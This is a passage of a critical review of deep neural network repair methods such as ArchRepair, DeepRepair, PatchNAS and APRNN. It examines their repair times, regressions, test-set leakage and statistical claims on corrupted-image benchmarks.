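### Repair times

On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of ArchRepair took 18 hours and 37 minutes. DeepRepair took 51 hours and 47 minutes, and Arachne, which changes only a few weights, took 2 hours and 31 minutes. Qi and colleagues think this confirms that repairing a block is a good compromise between speed and effectiveness.

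In ArchRepair's pilot study, retraining all the weights of ResNet-18 for 100 epochs took 24 minutes. ArchRepair took about 46 times as long as this whole-network retraining, which it was meant to improve on, so the compromise looks less attractive. ArchRepair is faster than whole-network repair only when that repair also includes time-consuming work on the images, as DeepRepair's does.

The rival methods' running times also depend heavily on the set-up. FSGMix took almost 29 hours in this comparison but 13 minutes in the later study by You and colleagues.

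### New design or more training?

Qi and colleagues also compared rebuilding a block with rebuilding a single layer on four networks. On CIFAR-10, rebuilding a block raised accuracy by 3.3 to 4.7 points, while rebuilding a layer changed it by between -0.4 and +1.9 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, rebuilding a block raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points on the three ResNets but lowered it by 1.9 points on DenseNet-121, where rebuilding a layer lowered it by 2.6.

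ArchRepair concludes that changing the architecture and the weights together works better than changing the weights alone. Its comparison of single-layer and block repair cannot show this, because both versions change the architecture. The comparison is also uneven, because the block version has far more designs to choose from and more weights to retrain. Under the graph rule, a single layer has two nodes and one edge, so the search can swap one operation but has no connections to rearrange.

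A proper test would retrain the same block on the same repair set and keep its original design. *RQ4 ablation study*, another page on the project website, instead refers back to the pilot study, where retraining a block of ResNet-18 gained 0.2 points, compared with 3.3 for ArchRepair. But the pilot chose its block by gradient alone, so it may have picked a different one. It also retrained on the original training images without the added failures, according to *Empirical study* on the same website. Either difference could account for part of the gap. For single layers of ResNet-18, changing only the weights did better, at 85.16%, than changing the architecture too, at 85.02%.

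Another repair paper that Ma co-wrote, *DARTSRepair* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to separating the two effects. Its method redesigned a CIFAR-10 classifier by searching for a new version of the unit that repeats throughout the network, guided by 1,000 failures caused by Gaussian noise. When the failures were used only in the search, the new network classified 18.27% of the held-out failures correctly. When they were also used to retrain the weights, it reached 87.77%, compared with 29.26% for DeepRepair. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the failures, though the researchers did not test the original design with the same training. A search guided by ordinary altered images instead of failures reached 17.19%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The design can still matter, since a search guided by glass-blur failures raised accuracy on all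 the noisy images from 32.58% to 48.33% without any corrupted images in the retraining. But in a preliminary trial with 1,000 randomly chosen noisy failures, the redesigned network corrected 14.06% of the held-out ones, or about 4,600 images, while the total number of correct answers on noisy images rose by only 240, so it must have misclassified more than 4,300 images that the original network got right.

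## Do the repaired networks stay accurate on everything else?

A repair that fixes a network's errors on thousands of foggy images may cause it to misclassify other images. The DeepRepair and ArchRepair papers check for this with three measures. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on the undegraded test photographs. Accuracy on the repaired corruption covers every foggy image, including those the network classified correctly before the repair. Accuracy on the other corruptions covers the 14 kinds of degraded image that the repair did not target.

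### DeepRepair's side effects

*DeepRepair* presents these checks as charts without exact figures. Yu and colleagues report that none of their repairs lowered accuracy on clean images. AllConvNet stayed at about 93%, while DenseNet and WideResNet improved.

The score on held-out failures excludes the corrupted images that the network already got right. The same charts include them, because Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on all 50,000 images of each corruption. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrowed. Since clean accuracy did not fall, corrupted accuracy must have risen, so the repairs fixed more answers than they broke.

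When one corruption guided the repair, DeepRepair also corrected many of AllConvNet's failures on the other 14, and more than any rival method did. It also corrected failures that the repair had not targeted in DenseNet and WideResNet, usually more with clustering than without, but the charts don't compare it with its rivals on those two networks. These gains are plausible because most of the retraining consists of AugMix's general operations, which help against corruptions that the network has never seen. But for this check Yu and colleagues went back to scoring only held-out failures, so a network repaired for fog could do well and still misclassify noisy images that it used to classify correctly.

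### ArchRepair's side effects

For the 2023 version of ArchRepair, Qi and colleagues tested six networks on four image collections and averaged five runs for each of the 24 combinations. The networks include VGG-16, an older plain design, and EfficientNet-B0, a compact one. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Averaged over the six networks, the accuracies are:

| Collection | Clean: original | DeepRepair | ArchRepair | Corrupted: original | DeepRepair | ArchRepair |
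|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 88.4% | 89.3% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.0% | 66.2% | 66.6% | 35.2% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.4% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet | 66.4% | 68.2% | 68.5% | 30.2% | 32.2% | 32.4% |

ArchRepair raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.00% to 88.53% on clean images and from 70.70% to 74.25% on corrupted ones. Across all 24 combinations, the average gain was 2.3 points on clean images and 2.6 on corrupted ones. The paper's introduction gives a larger gain on clean images, 3.939%, which matches the average for only four networks on CIFAR-10.

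Clean accuracy fell in one of the 24 cases. DenseNet-121 on Tiny-ImageNet dropped from 48.73% to 46.37%, although its corrupted accuracy rose by three points. DeepRepair and the five other rival methods also lowered this network's clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the network had almost reached its upper limit on this dataset, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a drop.

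Qi and colleagues also used ArchRepair to repair ResNet-18 separately for each corruption. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the repaired corruption rose in 14 of 15 cases, and the average gain over all 15 was 8.5 points. The largest gain was on low-contrast images, from 58.72% to 79.03%. The repair for JPEG compression lowered accuracy on compressed images from 78.75% to 77.97%. DeepRepair also lowered it, to 77.73%, and only SENSEI, of the five methods in this test, raised it. On Tiny-ImageNet, ArchRepair gained 1.2 points on average and lost accuracy on shot noise and snow. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the failure on shot noise, but not the ones on snow and JPEG compression.

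Bar charts show how each of these repaired networks performed on clean images and the other corruptions. Qi and colleagues write that the original network scored lower than the repaired ones "in most of the cases", and conclude that repair does not harm robustness. But the repaired networks may have scored lower in the remaining cases, so this result does not support their conclusion.

Ma and colleagues concede, under threats to validity, that the results may not carry over to other corruptions, but say they chose 15 diverse and widely used ones. However, all 15 come from one benchmark, and several are similar to each other, such as Gaussian noise and shot noise. Testing a network on one of these after repairing it for the other shows little about how it would handle an unfamiliar corruption.

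### ArchRepair against DeepRepair

ArchRepair was more accurate than DeepRepair on clean images in 16 of the 24 combinations. On corrupted images, it was more accurate in 19, with one tie. The average margin was about 0.4 points on both measures. The largest margin was 3.6 points, on clean images for VGG-16 with CIFAR-100. On EfficientNet-B0, DeepRepair was more accurate on clean images for three of the four collections.

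Qi and colleagues describe the results more favourably than this. They say ArchRepair has "much higher accuracy" on three of the six networks for Tiny-ImageNet, but it beat DeepRepair on those three by 0.04, 0.17 and 0.17 points. They also say in their summary that ArchRepair beat the best existing method on all six networks, although DeepRepair led by 0.8 points on EfficientNet-B0 with CIFAR-10.

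The ArchRepair paper tests the difference with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would allow. It reports $p = 0.00155$ for ArchRepair against DeepRepair, with $n = 120$ from five runs of each of the 24 combinations. The five runs use the same network and images, so they are not independent, and counting them separately overstates the evidence. The same test on the 24 averages gives a $p$ of about 0.11 for clean accuracy, too high to rule out chance. For corrupted accuracy it gives less than 0.001, so ArchRepair's advantage there is consistent, though small.

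Results for the same network also vary within the paper. ResNet-18 repaired with ArchRepair has a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 88.53% in one table and 90.18% in another. The figures are 86.68% and 88.16% for DeepRepair, and 85.09% and 88.45% for Arachne. The paper does not explain these gaps, which are larger than most of the differences between methods.

Qi and colleagues list their own implementation of the rival methods as another threat to validity. They say they addressed this by following the original configurations and having co-authors check the code. This is reassuring in DeepRepair's case, because five of ArchRepair's eight authors had also worked on that method.

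### Test images in the repair set

For each repair, Qi and colleagues train the network on 1,000 failures taken from the test images. They write that they leave these images out when scoring the repaired network. This makes the reported gain on clean CIFAR-10 images hard to interpret.

The original ResNet-18 classified 8,500 of the 10,000 test images correctly. If the researchers excluded the 1,000 failures used for repair, it would score 8,500 out of 9,000, or 94.4%, and the repaired network's 88.53% would be a loss of almost six points. If they scored both networks on all 10,000 images, the repaired network had already trained on a tenth of them with the correct labels. Learning those 1,000 without losing any others would have raised its accuracy to 95%. The original's 85.00% may already exclude the failures, but the same figure appears in the pilot study, where the researchers excluded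 no images.

The paper does not make clear which of these is right, so the gains in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 are poor evidence that the repair works on new images. The same is true of CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which also have 10,000 test images each. ImageNet has about 50,000, so the 1,000 failures could shift the result by up to two points, and the gains there were only 1.6 to 2.3 points.

The gains on repaired corruptions are better supported. Each corruption has 50,000 images, so leaving out 1,000 failures would raise the original ResNet-18's score by less than two points, compared with an average gain of 8.5. However, as in the DeepRepair experiments, the repair set and the test set can share photographs at different severities. The 1,000 failures can show up to 1,000 different photographs, so as many as 4,000 of the remaining 49,000 images can be the same photographs at other severities.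 In the tests on clean images and the other corruptions, up to a tenth of the images show photographs from the repair set.

A network that memorised the subjects of those photographs could therefore improve on all three checks. This matters more for ArchRepair than for DeepRepair, because ArchRepair trains on the failures themselves. It could account for some or all of ArchRepair's small lead. ArchRepair's discussion of threats to validity does not mention the overlap, and the DeepRepair preprint has no such discussion.

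Both teams also used the test images to choose the original networks, keeping the version of each that scored highest on them. This makes the original networks look slightly better than they are, which puts the repaired networks at a disadvantage in the comparison. You et al. criticise DeepRepair and FSGMix for using test images during repair or to select models, which they say is likely to cause data leakage or overfitting. In their own study, they used half the test set for repair and the other half for scoring, and selected models on separate validation images.

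### Weak original networks

The networks that ArchRepair improved were not well trained to begin with. ResNet-18 classified 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas AllConvNet, a plainer design, reached about 93% in the DeepRepair experiments. The two papers list almost the same training settings, so the reason for the gap is unclear. On ImageNet, ArchRepair raised DenseNet-121 from 67.85% to 70.09%. The ready-made DenseNet-121 that You and colleagues took from the software library TensorFlow scored 71.70% without repair on half of the standard ImageNet validation images.

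A repair that includes many more epochs of training may give a poorly trained network what its first training missed. ArchRepair's pilot study suggests that this explains only part of the gain, since retraining all the weights added just 0.7 points for ResNet-18, though it added two for ResNet-101. A network that is already well trained should gain less clean accuracy than ArchRepair's tables show.

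### Counting the broken answers

Even when accuracy really rises, a repaired network may get some inputs wrong that it used to get right. If ResNet-18 went from 8,500 to 8,853 correct answers, it may have gained 353 and lost none, or gained 1,000 and lost 647. Neither paper reports the number of these regressions. In the DARTSRepair trial with noisy images, repair corrected thousands of answers and broke almost as many.

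You and colleagues did count DeepRepair's regressions. They averaged 0.48% of the test images over five networks, compared with 1.94% for all the methods that adjust the whole network. On handwritten digits, DeepRepair corrected about 24 of 105 errors and introduced about 18 regressions. On photographs of faces, it corrected about 14 errors and introduced about as many regressions, so accuracy barely changed. As with FSGMix in the same study, the errors were on ordinary images, so the results are little evidence of how many errors DeepRepair can correct, but they do show that it can introduce regressions with little change in accuracy.

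The study did not test ArchRepair. It lists 36 methods, including ArchRepair, PatchNAS and *MetaRepair*, which comes from a 2024 paper that Ma co-wrote, but it tests only the 16 recent methods that the researchers could reproduce and adapt. All three are recent enough, so the researchers must have been unable to reproduce or adapt them, even though ArchRepair and the study share a co-author. No independent replication of ArchRepair seems to have appeared since.

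Avoiding regressions altogether is difficult. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do so at the technology company Fujitsu, using a classifier for images of cars. The researchers distinguish between keeping overall accuracy from falling and preserving every individual correct answer in the group of images under repair. Their tool searches for new values for a small number of weights, much as Arachne does. It can give a candidate a score of zero if the repaired network misclassifies even one image from a sample that was previously classified correctly.

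In the case study, the researchers tried 66 settings and ran each ten times. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling but could not preserve every correct answer. For images showing the front or back of a car, they could do both, but accuracy rose only slightly. When they allowed no regressions in either the training or the test images, they could repair very few failures, "e.g., 0 or 1". The case study involves one network and a different kind of repair, but it suggests that correcting many failures usually means accepting some regressions.

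### Leaving the old network in place

PatchNAS, the method of Fang and colleagues, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds two small parts, a gate and a patch network. The original network is divided into stages, which are much like ArchRepair's blocks. The gate uses each stage's output to estimate how sensitive the answer is to that stage's weights, because high sensitivity tends to go with failure. If the estimates add up to more than a set threshold, the patch network processes the input of the most sensitive stage, and the program adds the result to that stage's output. Otherwise, the network gives the same answer as before the repair.

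The network's original answers are therefore guaranteed to stay the same only when the gate stays closed. Fang and colleagues trained the patch on 100 failures plus the ordinary training images that opened the gate. These images numbered 2,747 for AllConvNet, or 5.5% of the training set, and 1,582 for DenseNet, or 3.2%. This trains the patch to classify such images correctly but doesn't guarantee that it will. PatchNAS had the highest accuracy in a test that combined clean and noisy images, but its accuracy on the clean ones could still have fallen.

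On held-out failures, with 100 failures to guide each repair, PatchNAS compares with DeepRepair as follows:

| Network | DeepRepair, mean score | PatchNAS, mean score | Corruptions on which PatchNAS leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 31.15% | 37.38% | 12 of 15 |
| WideResNet | 31.93% | 35.13% | 9 of 15 |
| DenseNet | 32.23% | 34.37% | 8 of 15 |

Much of PatchNAS's lead on the last two networks comes from pixelated images, on which DeepRepair does badly. On DenseNet, PatchNAS scored 47.58% on these images and DeepRepair scored 15.26%, but the two methods are level when pixelated images are left out. PatchNAS has a clearer advantage when the failures come from several corruptions at once, where it beat DeepRepair in all 12 comparisons by 0.3 to 8.3 points. An engineer also has less to send to each device, because the gate and patch together are 8% to 23% of the size of the original network.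 Fang and colleagues did not compare PatchNAS with ArchRepair.

*DeepPatch* keeps two complete networks, the original and a copy retrained on corrupted images. A third classifier sends images it labels clean to the original and images it labels corrupted to the copy. A clean image therefore gets the same answer as before the repair, as long as the classifier labels it clean.

Another line of work proves that a repair is correct for a defined set of inputs. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool called APRNN. An engineer defines a region of inputs by its corner points and specifies what the network must output for inputs in that region. If the corners are a photograph of a dog and two foggy versions of it, for example, the region contains every blend of the three. APRNN then adjusts the weights so that the network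 meets the requirement for all of these infinitely many images. Unlike ArchRepair, it leaves the network's design unchanged.

An earlier paper, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), shows how a finite calculation can cover the infinitely many images in a region. Many networks use only functions made of straight segments, so the region divides into pieces on which the output changes linearly. If a linear requirement such as "the score for dog exceeds the score for cat" holds at every corner of a piece, it holds throughout the piece, so the program only needs to enforce it at the corners.

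Tao and colleagues found that APRNN was more efficient, scaled better to large networks and generalised better than two earlier provable methods. They tested it on networks for handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and aircraft collision avoidance. The proof applies only to the regions the engineer defines, so the network's answers outside them can still change. Blends of a few known photographs cover very little of what a car's camera will record in fog.
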